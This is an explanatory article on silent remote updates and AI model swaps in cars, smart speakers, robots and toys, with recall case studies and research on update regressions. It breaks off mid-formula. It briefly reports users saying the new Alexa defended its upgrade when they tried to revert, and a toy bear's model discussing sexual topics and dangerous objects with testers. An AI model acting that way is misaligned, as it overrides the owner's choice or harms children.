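# Silent remote changes to the AI models that run cars, robots and smart speakers, and who answers for them

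## What is a silent model swap, and how does it reach a device?

A silent model swap is the replacement of the AI model that controls a device already in use, when the people affected aren't told about the change or aren't told how the device will now behave. It can happen to cars, robots, toys and smart speakers because their makers can update them over the internet long after the sale.

Something close to a silent model swap happened on Amazon's Echo speakers in January 2026, when Amazon began moving Prime subscribers from the old Alexa voice assistant to Alexa+, which runs on large language models, the kind of AI behind chatbots. The assistant in an owner's speaker could change overnight. The new one had a different voice and gave longer, chattier answers, and some owners found it slower or had trouble getting it to play music. *Amazon Starts Auto-Upgrading Prime Members to Alexa+ Without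 Warning* (Ticong, 2026) describes complaints from Reddit users, many of whom noticed only because Alexa sounded or behaved differently. Android Authority (2026) had reported the switch a few days earlier, on January 12. According to TechRadar's *Amazon is pushing Alexa+ upgrades on Prime members*, owners could not decline beforehand but could go back afterwards by saying "Alexa, exit Alexa+". Some Reddit users wrote that this command did not work, and a handful wrote that the assistant responded by defending the upgrade. Reddit complaints are not a fair sample of owners, and other users found the new assistant more capable.

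Firmware is the low-level software that makes a device's hardware work. It starts the machine, reads the microphones and runs the motors. Model weights are the numbers, often billions of them, that a neural network learns in training, and they largely determine its output for a given input. The controlling model is the trained model whose outputs determine what the device does, such as how a car steers or what a speaker says. An over-the-air (OTA) update is software or data that a device receives over a wireless network and installs without a workshop visit.

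Changes to weights are harder to inspect than changes to firmware. An engineer can compare two versions of an ordinary program and see which rule changed. Weights don't contain readable rules, so the engineer has to run both models and compare what they do.

### New weights on the device

The most familiar way to change a controlling model is to install a new one. *The Rise of the Software-Defined Vehicle* (Liotou, Tzelalidou and Christodoulou, 2026), a survey of cars whose functions depend mainly on software, describes the steps. The maker compiles the new software, checks that it is compatible with the hardware and the other modules, and tests it in a sandbox, a simulator or a digital twin (a software copy of the vehicle). It then sends the package with a cryptographic code that lets the car confirm where the package came from and that nobody altered it on the way. The car installs it,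 the affected units switch over together, and if something fails, the car automatically returns to the old version.

Most of these steps guard against a faulty delivery. The cryptographic code verifies where the update came from, and the device automatically returns to the old version if the new one fails. An installer would not detect a problem if the new model loaded cleanly but made a car take corners differently. Only the trial in simulation tests the model's behaviour, and it covers only the situations the maker thought to simulate.

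Liotou and colleagues also divide OTA updates into two classes. Firmware updates change core systems such as braking and steering and need extensive safety checks, while application updates change features such as navigation and entertainment, need less testing and ship faster. A driving model seems to fit neither class well, because it is a data file that a program loads, but it steers the car.

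Tesla began one large model swap on November 21, 2026, when a first wave of customers started receiving version 15 of Full Self-Driving (FSD), its driver-assistance system. *Tesla Rolls Out FSD v15 With a 25x Safety Claim* (Faisal, 2026) reports that Tesla's release notes describe an upgrade to "every part of the end-to-end driving network". At the core is a new vision encoder, the component that turns camera images into an understanding of the road. Tesla uses the same encoder in its Robotaxi service and its Optimus humanoid robot, so one round of retraining can reach three kinds of machine. Tesla planned the wider release for December, so for some weeks two Teslas that looked identical could be running different driving networks.

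Owners of smaller devices are even less involved in the process. Amazon says its devices receive software updates automatically whenever they are online.

### A different model on the server

Many devices leave the heavy computation to a data centre. The speaker records a request and sends it to a service with a fixed name, where a model works out a reply for the speaker to play. Whoever runs the service can switch the model behind that name at any time, and the next request goes to the new one. With this kind of server-side change, the device downloads nothing, does not restart and has no package to check or refuse, so the car's safeguards against a bad delivery do not apply.

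Alexa+ works largely like this. According to AWS, Amazon's cloud division, it gets its language models through Amazon Bedrock, a cloud service for AI models. Amazon's email to owners described updating "the devices registered to this account", which suggests a download, but most of the change was probably in the data centre. The changes did not end in January. Kowatek's *Rebuilding Alexa*, a repost of a VentureBeat article, quotes Daniel Rausch, the Amazon vice-president in charge of Alexa and Echo, as saying that Alexa would stay "model agnostic" and "continue to evolve with the best models available anywhere on Bedrock". Owners therefore have no assurance that the model they use today will still be in use in six months.

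Companies also increasingly run the most advanced robot models in their own data centres, according to *Governable Individuals* (Qin, Luan and colleagues, 2026), a paper on how to keep control of robots that go on learning after deployment. Suppliers retire and replace those models on their own schedules, so the model behind a stable name can change "without anyone breaking a promise". Google DeepMind's Gemini Robotics family has a cloud version and an on-device version of nominally the same model, so a buyer cannot tell from the family name alone whether a change would happen on the supplier's servers or on the robot itself.

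Both kinds of change can also affect a single device. The Echo Dot that Amazon (2026) launched in October has a chip for on-device AI that detects conversation and filters out background noise. An OTA update could alter what such a speaker picks up, and a server-side change could alter its replies.

### The same weights with new instructions

A maker can change how a device behaves without changing the model's weights. The model also runs with settings (a driving system might have one for how large a gap to leave to the car ahead) and with system instructions, which are text the operator places before every request to set the tone, the permitted topics and the available tools. If a toy company deletes one line about subjects to avoid, it changes what the toy will talk about with a child, even though the model version stays the same.

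A less obvious case is routing, in which software called a router passes each request to one of several models. AWS's *Understanding intelligent prompt routing in Amazon Bedrock* describes one such product. The customer's software sends every request to one address, and the router predicts how good each model's response would be, then picks a model based on both quality and cost. That router chooses only among models in the same family, while the one in Alexa+ chooses across families. Amazon says the Alexa+ router matches each request to the best model for the task from a set that includes Amazon's Nova and Anthropic's Claude, partly to keep the assistant fast.

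If Amazon gave speed a little more weight in that router, some requests would go to a different model than they did last week, even though nobody had released anything new. There may then be no single date on which a given speaker changed. Amazon also adjusts every model in the system to reflect Alexa's personality. That is sensible product design, but it removes the change in voice and manner that alerted many owners in January.

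### How silent is silent?

Some changes come with no notice. Server-side and routing changes can easily go unannounced because nothing happens on the device that would prompt a message. Amazon's description of its router doesn't mention telling the owner which model answered.

Other updates are announced without details of what changed. An Amazon help page lists the current software for its Smart Plug as version 301000212, with only a general statement that updates usually improve performance, add features and fix security issues. The missing detail hardly matters for a plug, but it matters more for a car, where the same thing happens. 24/7 Wall St.'s *Tesla FSD V14.3.13 rolls out with unchanged release notes* (2026) relays a post from October 24 reporting a new FSD version with the same notes as its predecessor. 24/7 Wall St. plausibly took the unchanged notes as a sign of bug fixes, but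 a driver could not confirm that from the notes or learn which bugs Tesla had fixed.

A notice can also be wordy and still omit how the device's behaviour will change. Thurrott's *Amazon Starts Pushing Alexa+ to Prime Members with Echo Devices* quotes the email that Prime members received, which promised a "new, conversational, and more delightful Alexa experience". "Conversational" hints at longer answers, but nothing in the phrase would prepare an owner for a slower response or for trouble with a request that used to work.

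Tesla's notes for FSD v15 describe some changes clearly and others vaguely. The Chinese text in 纯电星球News' *特斯拉FSD v15开始推送，安全关键场景处理能力提升25倍* (2026) tells drivers that the car can now slow down when passing speed cameras. It also promises "more natural" speed control in school zones and bad weather, which could mean that the car now passes a school faster or slower. The headline claim is a 25-fold improvement in safety-critical situations, but Faisal points out that Tesla has published neither the underlying rate nor the data. Electrek, a news site on electric vehicles, estimates that the claim would mean roughly 50,000 miles between critical interventions by the driver. Even if that is right, an average over all driving doesn't show where the remaining errors occur.

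### Who can see the change

Several parties can stand between a model and the person in front of the device. AWS lists Bose, Sonos, LG, Samsung and BMW among the companies whose products now include Alexa+. In a BMW with Alexa+, the model supplier is Anthropic when the router selects Claude and Amazon when it selects Nova. Amazon runs the assistant in either case. BMW is the device maker and a dealership is the seller. The driver is the owner or operator, though with a company car the owner and operator are different parties. A bystander is someone whom the device affects but who neither owns nor operates it, such as a passenger, or a pedestrian when the model steers the car. The regulator is the public body that approves the product or polices it afterwards.

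The model supplier, the device maker and the seller know different things about a swap. The supplier knows when it replaces a model but may know little about the devices that use it. The device maker knows what is in the packages it builds itself. When it rents a model that runs in someone else's data centre, it sees the model name it requested and the answers that come back, and Qin and colleagues argue that the name is no longer evidence of which model is answering. The seller usually has no role after the sale, since neither OTA updates nor server-side changes pass through the shop.

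Owners can check a version number. Amazon's *Check Your Echo Device's Software Version* explains that an Echo's number appears in the Alexa app, under the device's settings. But that number identifies the software on the speaker, so it need not change when a model on the server does. Bystanders can only observe the device's behaviour. The regulator has the information that the law requires the maker to file and any that it can demand in an investigation, which varies a great deal between a car and a speaker.

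These gaps become expensive when something breaks. *When A Hacked Robot Breaks Something, Which Policy Pays?* (Hinton, 2026) quotes an interview with Yoav Levy, who runs Upstream, a company that monitors connected vehicles and is expanding into robots. Levy observed that hacking, faulty software and bad configuration can all lead a robot to do the same damage, and that each cause can point to a different party. He sells the monitoring that would tell these causes apart, so he benefits if the problem looks hard, but his point still seems right. A model swap adds another possible cause, because the new model can do the job differently even when nobody has hacked the robot, the software has no bug in the ordinary sense and the set-up is correct.

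### How often devices change

The best recent count of over-the-air (OTA) releases covers passenger cars in China. *智能车的陷阱* (2026), an article in the Chinese motor-trade magazine 汽车商业评论, draws on a study by the magazine and the company 艾拉比 (Abup). Carmakers issued 505 OTA version releases in the first half of 2026, up from 258 a year earlier. The 2026 releases covered 74 brands and 297 models and contained 5,717 function updates, or about 950 a month. Slightly more than half of these updates added a function, and the rest adjusted an existing one.

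Nearly half of the updates, 2,773, changed cabin features such as screens, voice control, maps and apps. Driving functions accounted for 1,457, or 25.5%. Of these, 757 changed driver assistance on the road, 461 changed parking and 194 changed active safety.

汽车商业评论 warns that a new driving architecture and a small interface tweak can each count as one of the 1,457 items, and that makers divide up their updates differently. XPeng, which concentrates its releases on major changes to its driving system, issued only nine in the half-year, while BYD's brands issued 93. The number of controlling models that changed is unknown, as is how well the changes went. For BYD, the busiest company in the study, the data included no installation success rate, no rate of returns to the old version and no trend in complaints.

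A count of over-the-air releases also misses server-side changes, which can reach far more people at once. Amazon says hundreds of millions of customers use the new Alexa.

Qin and colleagues, writing in July 2026, knew of no documented robotics incident in which a supplier had replaced a served model while keeping its name, and news coverage up to early December does not appear to contain one either. This is weak evidence that it has not happened, because such a swap would be hard to detect from outside. When the researchers gave a 24-question behavioural test to two leading models from different companies, both answered every question identically, so the test could not have revealed a switch from one to the other. The researchers acknowledge that a longer test might have distinguished them. Their concern about robots is based on how suppliers run their services rather than on any recorded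 accident.

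## What has happened when devices were changed remotely?

There are no documented cases involving robots yet, but there are several involving cars. US carmakers must give the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the federal regulator for vehicle safety, an account of every safety defect they recall. A recall is a formal, publicly recorded campaign to fix such a defect, and the fix can itself be an over-the-air (OTA) update. Carmakers write these accounts themselves, and they tend to cover dates and technical causes well but reveal little about why testing missed the fault. There is no comparable register for speakers and toys, so the evidence on them comes mostly from company announcements, journalists and Reddit.

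Recall records are also lopsided because they contain only failures. In 2018, after the testing organisation Consumer Reports found problems with the original Tesla Model 3's brakes, Tesla shortened the car's stopping distance with a remote update. Consumer Reports' *OTA Car Software Updates* describes this case and two of the failures below, and the organisation's experts consider the risk of a failed update low.

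### Tesla's FSD Beta 10.3

Late on Saturday, October 23, 2021, Tesla sent the Full Self-Driving Beta 10.3 update to owners in its early-access programme. By the next morning, some were reporting false collision warnings and emergency braking they had not initiated.

According to Tesla's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 21V-846* (2021), the problem was in the link between two of the car's chips. One chip slept while the parked car was in Sentry Mode, which watches for intruders, or on standby for Summon, which lets the owner move the car remotely. With the new release, the chips could lose contact when the sleeping one woke. The neural networks that analyse video on that chip then ran less consistently and could calculate a negative velocity for other vehicles. Tesla doesn't explain further, but presumably the emergency braking reacted because a car ahead seemed to be coming towards the Tesla.

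Tesla attributed the networks' bad output to a change in the software around them, not to the networks' weights. An engineer who checked only that the car had the right model file would have found nothing wrong.

Within hours, Tesla cancelled the release on cars that had not installed it. On the others, it restored an earlier version, switched off collision warnings and automatic emergency braking, or did both. By Sunday evening its engineers could reproduce the fault at will, and on Monday they began sending out a corrected release and switching the safety features back on. Some owners drove for about a day without automatic emergency braking because of this second remote change, which Tesla made to contain the first. In its account, Tesla does not say whether it told them.

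Tesla decided on October 26 to issue a recall, though it had not issued one a month earlier when it shipped an update for detecting emergency lights. It had received 39 customer reports that were or might be related to the problem, about one for every 300 cars, and knew of no crashes or injuries. In its first filing, three days later, Tesla counted 11,704 cars, of which 17 still lacked the fix. In December, it amended the filing, raising the total to 11,728 and reporting that every car had a corrected version by November 12. Tesla planned to mail the recall letters to owners on December 28, about two months after most of them had received the repair.

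### Volvo's brakes

Volvo's case was more dangerous and took much longer to come to light. Volvo had recalled cars whose rear-view cameras could fail, and had sent out an over-the-air update to fix the problem. According to NHTSA, that update introduced a fault in the brakes.

Because of the fault, pressing the brake pedal could produce no braking at all, but only after an unusual sequence of events. The driver had to coast downhill for about a minute and 40 seconds without touching the pedals, using "B" mode in a Volvo plug-in hybrid or One Pedal Drive in a Volvo electric car. Both modes slow the car through the electric motor when the driver lifts off the accelerator. Volvo's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25V392* (2025) states that drivers would get no warning before the brakes failed.

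Volvo had released the faulty brake software, version 3.5.14, on April 25, 2025. It received the first report of the symptom on May 13, but its engineers could not reproduce the problem until June 11. It sent customers a safety notice the next day and launched the recall with new software on June 16. By then, affected cars had been on the road with the fault for up to seven weeks, compared with about two days for Tesla's. This is probably partly because the faults appeared at different rates. Many Teslas wake from Sentry Mode every morning, while few drivers coast down a long hill without touching a pedal, and a test programme could easily leave that situation out.

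Volvo received three reports of related accidents, none with injuries. NHTSA described one serious incident captured on camera. The number of cars is not fully certain, because Volvo first reported 14,014 in the US and reduced that to 11,469 twelve days later. Another Volvo document adds 1,986 in Canada. The first US filing names Volvo as the maker of the brake software, while the second names Continental, a German supplier. The difference may only reflect how the forms were filled in, but who made the software would matter a good deal in court.

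Volvo's letter to owners, *Safety Recall Notice* (2025), cites "a software problem" and urges them to accept the new over-the-air download as soon as possible. It does not mention that an earlier download, the camera fix, had caused the problem. NHTSA disclosed this in a warning it issued because about 1,000 of the cars still lacked the new software on July 15.

### The Jeep that lost power

On October 10, 2025, owners of the Jeep Wrangler 4xe, a plug-in hybrid, began installing an update for Uconnect, the car's screen and connectivity system. Some then reported error messages and sudden losses of power while driving, according to the Cars.com article *24,000-Plus Jeep Wrangler 4xe PHEVs Recalled for Software Update Issue*. The update could disrupt communication between the unit that connects the car to outside networks and the processor that runs the hybrid drive. That processor could then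 restart while the car was moving.

A driver would have little reason to expect this from an update to the car's connectivity. Similarly, in the Volvo case, a repair meant for a camera damaged the brakes. In both cases, even an accurate description of the intended change would have misled the owner about the risk.

FCA US's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25V710* (2025) describes how the company learned of the problem. FCA US, the Stellantis subsidiary that makes Jeeps, began receiving reports on October 10 and opened an investigation on October 14. That same day, NHTSA telephoned to say that it had more than 200 complaints and had seen discussion in online forums, and the Canadian regulator emailed with seven more complaints. By October 15, FCA US had found 111 customer-assistance records and 69 field reports that might be related. It knew of no accidents or injuries. On October 16 it concluded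 that 24,238 cars had a safety defect, a figure it took from its records of which cars had received the update.

FCA US's short-term fix for the power losses caused by the bad OTA update was what it called "an update to the backend policy". This suggests that it changed something on its own servers rather than installing new software in each car, though it didn't explain what the policy controlled. An owner would have had even less chance of noticing a server-side change than the OTA update.

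FCA US was franker than Volvo in its letter to owners, *Important Safety Recall*, which named the over-the-air software as the cause. It also told them that the final remedy was not ready. How the case ended is unclear. Consumer Reports writes that Jeep's maker fixed the problem with another over-the-air update, but a recall-lookup page, *Loss of drive power from over-the-air software update*, still listed the remedy as under development in May 2026. Consumer Reports may be counting the interim measure as the fix.

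### Xiaomi takes back some horsepower

Tesla, Volvo and FCA US made mistakes, but Xiaomi, the Chinese phone and car maker, restricted its car deliberately. In spring 2025, its update 1.7.0 cut the power of the SU7 Ultra, an electric saloon that Xiaomi had promoted for its 1,548 horsepower, to about 900 horsepower in normal driving. To restore full power, an owner had to set a qualifying lap time at a racetrack that Xiaomi had approved, and the car's sensors had to confirm the result. The update also added a 60-second wait before drivers could use launch control, which gives the fastest possible start.

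According to Stumpf (2025), in *The Xiaomi SU7 Lost 600 HP In A Software Update*, Xiaomi cut the car's power for safety, arguing that full power was meant for a track, with suitable tyres and preparation. Some owners agreed, but others objected that they had paid for the power. After the update, the car could no longer reach 100 km/h in the advertised time of under two seconds.

Accounts differ on what owners knew beforehand. Smy, in *Chinese brand apologises to buyers after halving EV's power via remote update*, reports that Xiaomi made the change without telling them. In its May 7 apology, as Dao Insights translates it, Xiaomi admits that it "failed to fully consult our users" and had not explained the feature clearly. That would fit a change that Xiaomi had mentioned but described badly.

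Xiaomi said that it had suspended the rollout and that owners who had already installed the update, an unspecified "small number", would have to wait four to eight weeks for a new version. Undoing an update takes longer than stopping one because the company has to build and test a replacement. Several reports give the impression that Xiaomi restored the power at once, which its statement did not claim.

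### China's "battery locking" dispute

In China in spring 2026, carmakers were accused of doing something similar to batteries and hiding it. "Battery locking" means using an OTA update to limit how far a battery can charge or discharge, without telling the owner. A carmaker might do this to reduce the risk of fire in cells it knows are weak. The limit would also slow the battery's ageing and so save money on warranty replacements.

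China National Radio reported complaints from owners that, after an update, their cars' range had fallen from 500 km to barely 300 km and fast charging took 70 minutes instead of 40. Gasgoo, a Chinese motor-industry news site, relays these complaints in *Who "Stole" Your EV's Range?*, along with a CCTV report on how dealers responded. Staff told owners that their cars had no fault and pointed to cold winter weather, but also mentioned "system optimizations" for battery safety. They did not answer directly when owners asked whether the battery settings had changed.

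A report by CCTV, the state broadcaster, then made this a national story. According to the summary in *BYD, Tesla, and Six Other Carmakers Deny Report* (Zhang and Xiao, 2026), CCTV said that complaints about battery locking on the official consumer platform had risen nearly fourfold in a year, to more than 12,000 in March. Regulators had supposedly summoned eight carmakers and opened investigations into three of them, and two had withdrawn their updates and promised to restore performance.

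CCTV later corrected that second part, saying that the eight summonses dated from 2020 onwards and concerned various issues, including sudden acceleration, battery fires and OTA updates. The correction itself was based on "incomplete statistics". The China Association of Automobile Manufacturers checked with regulators and companies and said that the authorities had taken no enforcement action over battery locking.

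CCTV had not named the eight companies, but a list of names soon circulated on social media. The list reportedly came from asking an AI system, according to Gasgoo's *First SAIC-GM-Wuling and Huawei vehicle launches* (2026). On May 9, BYD, Tesla, XPeng, Li Auto, Nio, Aito, Zeekr and GAC Aion all denied the story, and several threatened legal action. The companies mainly denied that regulators had summoned or investigated them, which is a narrower claim than never having restricted a battery.

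Fairly little remains without the retracted claims. Many owners have complained, but nobody has a reliable count. CCTV gives a figure of 12,000 for one month, while Zhang and Xiao give 280 active cases on one complaints site and 45,691 on another. Numbers that far apart can hardly be counts of the same thing. CleanTechnica's *What The Heck Is Going On With OTA Cuts To EV Range* searched the reporting for the companies and models behind the complaints and could not find them.

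Isolated complaints don't seem to be enough to confirm that battery locking exists, though Gasgoo argues that they are. A complaint shows that an owner lost range, but batteries also lose capacity with age and perform worse in the cold. To identify the cause, someone would have to compare the car's settings before and after the update, and only the maker has those records. Gasgoo's list of the makers' motives is also weak evidence, because Gasgoo got it by asking the chatbot DeepSeek.

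There is better evidence that this has happened at least once. Some years earlier, the Chinese electric carmaker WM Motor used an over-the-air update to cap charging voltage and discharge power on its EX5 after several of the cars had caught fire, and the China Consumers Association criticised it. Since 2019, owners outside China have been suing over range lost after updates. Some of the 2026 complaints are therefore plausibly justified, but no public evidence ties a particular maker to a hidden restriction that year.

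### Amazon's and Google's speakers

Amazon's move to Alexa+ is the clearest case of a company replacing the learned model behind a device people already owned. Vice quotes a notice that Amazon displayed on Echo devices before the upgrade, telling owners that the upgrade would take a few minutes and "won't require any action from you". Many owners still felt that they had received no warning, and Ticong's headline used those words.

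Both accounts can be true. It is easy to ignore a message about a promised improvement that requires no action, and several people in a household may talk to the speaker without ever seeing the message.

One owner told Android Authority of being "flooded with ads" after returning to the old Alexa, and Storyboard18 reports that a few others received repeated prompts to switch to the new version again. These few anecdotes do not show that Amazon did this to everyone who went back.

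Amazon has not published how many speakers it switched automatically. It says "tens of millions" of people joined the early-access programme for Alexa+, which ran until Amazon opened the service to all US customers in February 2026. Because the automatic upgrades began in January, that total may include people who never asked to join. Amazon also reports that customers interact with Alexa+ more than twice as much as before. It takes this as a sign that they like it, but people also interact more with an assistant when they have to repeat their requests.

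In a smaller change in October 2026, Amazon removed the voice commands for the AUX socket, which connects an external player by cable, from four Echo models launched between 2018 and 2020. The socket still works, and owners can control it from the Alexa app. *Amazon is taking away this Alexa feature from Echo speakers* (Keverenge, 2026) notes that Amazon emailed the affected customers and said that very few people used the commands, but did not give a number or explain why it was removing them. The loss was minor, and Amazon gave better notice than it had for Alexa+, because it told customers exactly what would stop working.

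Google has moved more slowly. In autumn 2025 it began offering Gemini for Home, its assistant based on large language models, as an optional replacement for Google Assistant on its speakers and displays. *Google Assistant will stop working on smart speakers and displays* (Schenck, 2026) reports that Gemini will replace Assistant on all these devices from August 2, 2027. Owners who dislike Gemini will then be unable to return to Assistant. *I replaced Google Assistant with Gemini across my smart home* (Grush, 2026) describes the remaining choice as upgrading within about eight months or moving to newer hardware.

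Eight months' notice of a named change is far more than Echo owners had. But there was still some pressure to switch. Steele (2026), in *Gemini for Home is winning praise from new users*, describes a Nest Mini speaker owner who held out for a long time and finally switched to stop the notifications about Gemini.

That owner expected the result to be horrible and was pleasantly surprised by how quickly Gemini turned the lights on and off. Steele reports that the switch had brought mostly complaints until then, and that users noticed the improvement in speed particularly after a recent update. Storyboard18 had earlier mentioned inaccurate alerts and misidentified activity from Google's Gemini features for the home. Opinions about "Gemini for Home" from different months may therefore describe noticeably different systems. This makes it hard to judge a swap by early complaints, or to rely on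 a good review once the maker has changed the system again.

### The Kumma bear

Kumma, a talking teddy bear from FoloToy, used an OpenAI model to generate its speech. In November 2025 the US consumer group PIRG reported that in its tests the bear had discussed sexual topics and told testers where to find dangerous household objects. OpenAI cut off FoloToy's access, and FoloToy took the bear off the market for a safety review. When Kumma went back on sale later that month, it used a newer OpenAI model.

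Here, replacing the model was part of the remedy, and there were strong reasons to do it quickly. The case also shows that more than one company can change such a toy. OpenAI could silence the bear by closing an account, and FoloToy could give it a different model without touching the toy. Parents who already owned the bear had, at best, read news stories about the old model, from which they could learn little about how the new one would talk to their child. A newer model is not necessarily safer for a four-year-old. It is unclear how many bears were already in homes.

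### Sorting the cases

The cases differ in what the company changed and in what it told owners about the effect on the device.

| Case | What the company changed | Did it replace a learned model? | What owners heard about the change in behaviour |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tesla FSD Beta 10.3 | Driving software, including a link between chips | Not as the cause of the fault | Nothing beforehand; Tesla did not know |
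| Volvo brakes | Brake-control software | No | Nothing beforehand; Volvo did not know |
| Jeep 4xe | Connectivity software | No | Nothing beforehand; FCA US did not know |
| Xiaomi SU7 Ultra | A power limit | No | Disputed; at best a poor explanation |
| "Battery locking" | Battery limits, according to complaints | No | Nothing, according to complaints |
| Alexa+ | The assistant's models | Yes | A promise of a better experience |
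| Echo AUX commands | One voice function | Apparently not | An email naming the function |
| Gemini for Home | The assistant's models | Yes | A choice until August 2027 |
| Kumma | The model behind the bear's speech | Yes | News coverage, with little on the new model |

Ordinary software caused the three cases that put people in physical danger on the road. The three clear replacements of a learned model were all in home devices, where the usual harm was annoyance, though the Kumma case was more serious. These cases don't show that swapping a driving model is safe. Tesla's version 15 is such a swap, and it has been on the road for only two weeks. The driving style of Waymo's robotaxis has also changed. An investigator can try to reproduce a brake failure, but a slight decline in how well a car judges gaps may show up only in statistics that outsiders don't have.

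Few of these changes were completely silent, with no notice at all. The battery complaints allege such changes but remain unproven. Tesla's temporary removal of emergency braking and FCA US's adjustment on its servers may also qualify, and both were attempts to protect drivers. Companies far more often gave notice without saying how the device would behave. Alexa+ is the clearest example, and Consumer Reports found the same practice among carmakers. Its lead technician, Michael Crossen, criticized phrases such as "general improvements" as unclear.

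Better notices would have helped the owners of Echo speakers and Xiaomi cars, because those companies knew what they were changing. Volvo could not have warned the driver on a long hill about a fault it had not found. It could only have protected drivers by testing the update before release and taking the first customer's report seriously. Customers discovered nearly all the faults in this record, so it probably omits changes too subtle for them to notice.

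## Why can a better model behave worse for the people who rely on it?

A new model can make fewer mistakes than the old one and still fail at things the old one did reliably. Makers usually report a model's quality as an average, such as the share of test cases it gets right, and an average doesn't show which cases changed. Those changes can matter more than the average to the person using the device, because people learn what they can leave to a machine and what they have to watch.

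### Counting what an update breaks

A negative flip is a case that the old model handled correctly and the new one gets wrong. According to *Mitigating Negative Flips via Margin Preserving Training* (2025), a paper on models that sort inputs into categories, negative flips are most likely when an update adds new categories. For example, a car that learns to recognise electric scooters could start mistaking some bicycles for them. Even a confident answer can flip if retraining slightly moves the boundary between two categories.

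Bansal, Nushi and colleagues (2019), in *A Case for Backward Compatibility for Human-AI Teams*, proposed a simple measure of how much an update preserves:

compatibility = cases that both models get right ÷ cases that the old model gets right

A score of 100% means that nothing that used to work has broken. Suppose an update raises a model's accuracy from 95% to 96%, but 2% of all cases flip from right to wrong. For 1,000 tasks, the results look like this:

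| | New model right | New model wrong | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Old model right | 930 | 20 | 950 |
| Old model wrong | 30 | 20 | 50 |
| Total | 960 | 40 | 1,000 |

Out of every 1,000 familiar tasks, the old model handled 950. The new model still handles 930 of those, a compatibility of 97.9%, and fails at the other 20. It fails less often overall (40 tasks instead of 50), but the owner had no reason to expect half of its failures, because those tasks used to work.

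The two averages would not have shown this, because a rise from 95% to 96% is consistent with anything from 0 to 40 negative flips per 1,000 tasks. The compatibility score is also limited because it counts all flips equally, whether a speaker mishears the name of a song or a car misjudges a distance.

### Relying on the old model's habits

A negative flip does the most harm when the user trusts the machine in that case, because someone who always checks the answer will catch the new mistake. Bansal and colleagues give the example of a doctor who uses an AI system to predict which patients will return to hospital. Over a year, the doctor learns that its advice on elderly patients is reliable. The developer then installs a version that is more accurate overall but makes its errors on elderly patients, and the doctor keeps trusting its advice about them.

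A 2019 study tested this idea with a game. Workers hired online judged whether objects on an imaginary assembly line were defective, with advice from an AI called Marvin that was right 80% of the time. Accepting correct advice earned 4 cents, and accepting wrong advice cost 16. Players could instead have the correct answer worked out for them, which earned nothing. Someone who always accepted Marvin's advice would break even on average, so the only way to make money was to learn when Marvin was wrong. It might, for instance, be wrong about every blue square.

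Halfway through the 150 rounds, the researchers replaced Marvin with a version that was right 85% of the time. Some players got a version whose mistakes were a subset of the old ones, such as small blue squares only, and they did better than before. Others got a version that made mistakes on new kinds of objects, and until they learned the new pattern, they did worse than players whose Marvin had not improved. Even a player who accepted all of the new Marvin's answers would have earned about a cent per object, so the losses came from players' outdated expectations.

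Players in the game saw the result of every decision immediately and could relearn within a few dozen rounds, but drivers get far less practice. If Electrek's estimate of 50,000 miles between critical interventions is right for version 15 of Tesla's Full Self-Driving, someone who drives 12,000 miles a year would experience one about every four years, so personal experience could hardly correct a wrong belief about where the system fails. Bansal and colleagues mention updates to Tesla's Autopilot as a similar problem, but they did not test drivers, so it is uncertain how strongly the effect applies on the road.

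Developers can reduce the problem during training. Training normally penalises every error equally. Bansal and colleagues added an adjustable extra penalty for errors on cases the old model got right. In their tests on predicting reoffending, hospital deaths and loan defaults, a moderate extra penalty made updates more compatible with little loss of accuracy. Pushing compatibility close to 100% reduced accuracy more, because the new model had less room to improve.

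### How much do real updates break?

Without such a penalty, retraining can introduce many new errors. In the same study, a simple model for predicting hospital deaths improved clearly when the researchers trained it on 5,000 examples instead of 200, but it made mistakes on 60% of the cases that the first version had got right. That is an unusually large increase in training data, and a maker would rarely ship a model trained on only 200 examples.

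More recent measurements come from language models. Sheng and Lu (2026), in *No Universal Signal Predicts Sample-Level LLM Regression under Version Updates*, compared successive releases of small open models on questions with known answers. These are some of their results:

| Update | Test | Change in accuracy (percentage points) | Old correct answers that became wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 2.5 to Qwen 3 | School maths problems | +3.1 | 2.6% |
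| Qwen 2.5 to Qwen 3 | Multiple-choice questions | +2.1 | 29.3% |
| Gemma 1.1 to Gemma 2 | Multiple-choice questions | +14.2 | 24.7% |
| Mistral 0.2 to Mistral 0.3 | Competition maths problems | +1.8 | 55.2% |

The gain in accuracy doesn't reliably predict the number of flips. Gemma improved far more than Qwen on the multiple-choice questions, yet each lost about a quarter or more of its old correct answers. Flips were rarest on tasks the old model already did well. Qwen 2.5 had solved about nine in ten of the school maths problems, compared with four in ten of the multiple-choice questions.

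These percentages probably exaggerate what an owner would notice. A weak model gets some hard questions right by luck, and losing a lucky answer counts as a negative flip. The models also date from 2023 to 2025 and are far weaker than today's best, so the exact rates would not apply to a current car or speaker.

To separate real changes from luck, Cacioli (2026), in *Beyond the Mean*, asked each model the same 2,000 multiple-choice questions ten times. Average accuracy rose by 2.8 points from Qwen 2.5 to Qwen 3, but the new version did reliably better on 306 questions and reliably worse on 254. It improved in economics, physics and psychology and got worse in law, so someone who used it only for legal questions would have been better off with the old one.

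Cacioli also reports that 254 losses is within the range produced by randomly shuffling the version labels. But shuffling seems only to reverse the direction of a change, so it tests whether gains outnumber losses and cannot show that individual questions stayed the same. Among the questions that changed, the typical shift was nine answers in ten, which is hard to attribute to luck.

Makers who ask a model each question only once will miss some changes in its behavior. For a similar update of Meta's Llama model, repeated sampling found changes on 425 questions, but single answers showed no change on 179 of them.

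It would help if software could spot a likely flip as it happens and use the old model for that request. Sheng and Lu tried this by sending the riskiest 10% of requests back to the old version. This clearly raised accuracy in only one of three trials, by 1.8 points. It didn't help more because the old version also got some requests wrong that the new one would have got right. No single warning sign worked across all tasks and updates.

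Some evidence also comes from physical robots. *Co-Evolving Robot Orchestrators and Policies through Deployment* (2026) describes a system that retrains a robot's policy, the model that chooses its movements, and tries out each new version before adopting it. On one task, retraining raised the robot's successes from 7 to 14 out of 20 tests. On another, the new policy failed several of its trial runs, and the system went back to the old one. These are only two retrained policies, but in the second case the trial runs prevented a lasting drop in performance.

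### Why rare dangers are hard to test

A failure that occurs in a third of attempts shows up quickly in testing. The dangerous failures of a finished product are usually much rarer, and the number of test runs needed to detect them grows steeply with their rarity.

Suppose the old version fails dangerously once in 10,000 runs and the new one twice. A tester wants at most a 5% chance of a false alarm if the versions are equally safe, and an 80% chance of detecting the doubling if it is real. The standard formula for the number of runs per version is:

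n ≈ (1.96 + 0.84)² × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] ÷ (p₂ − p₁)²

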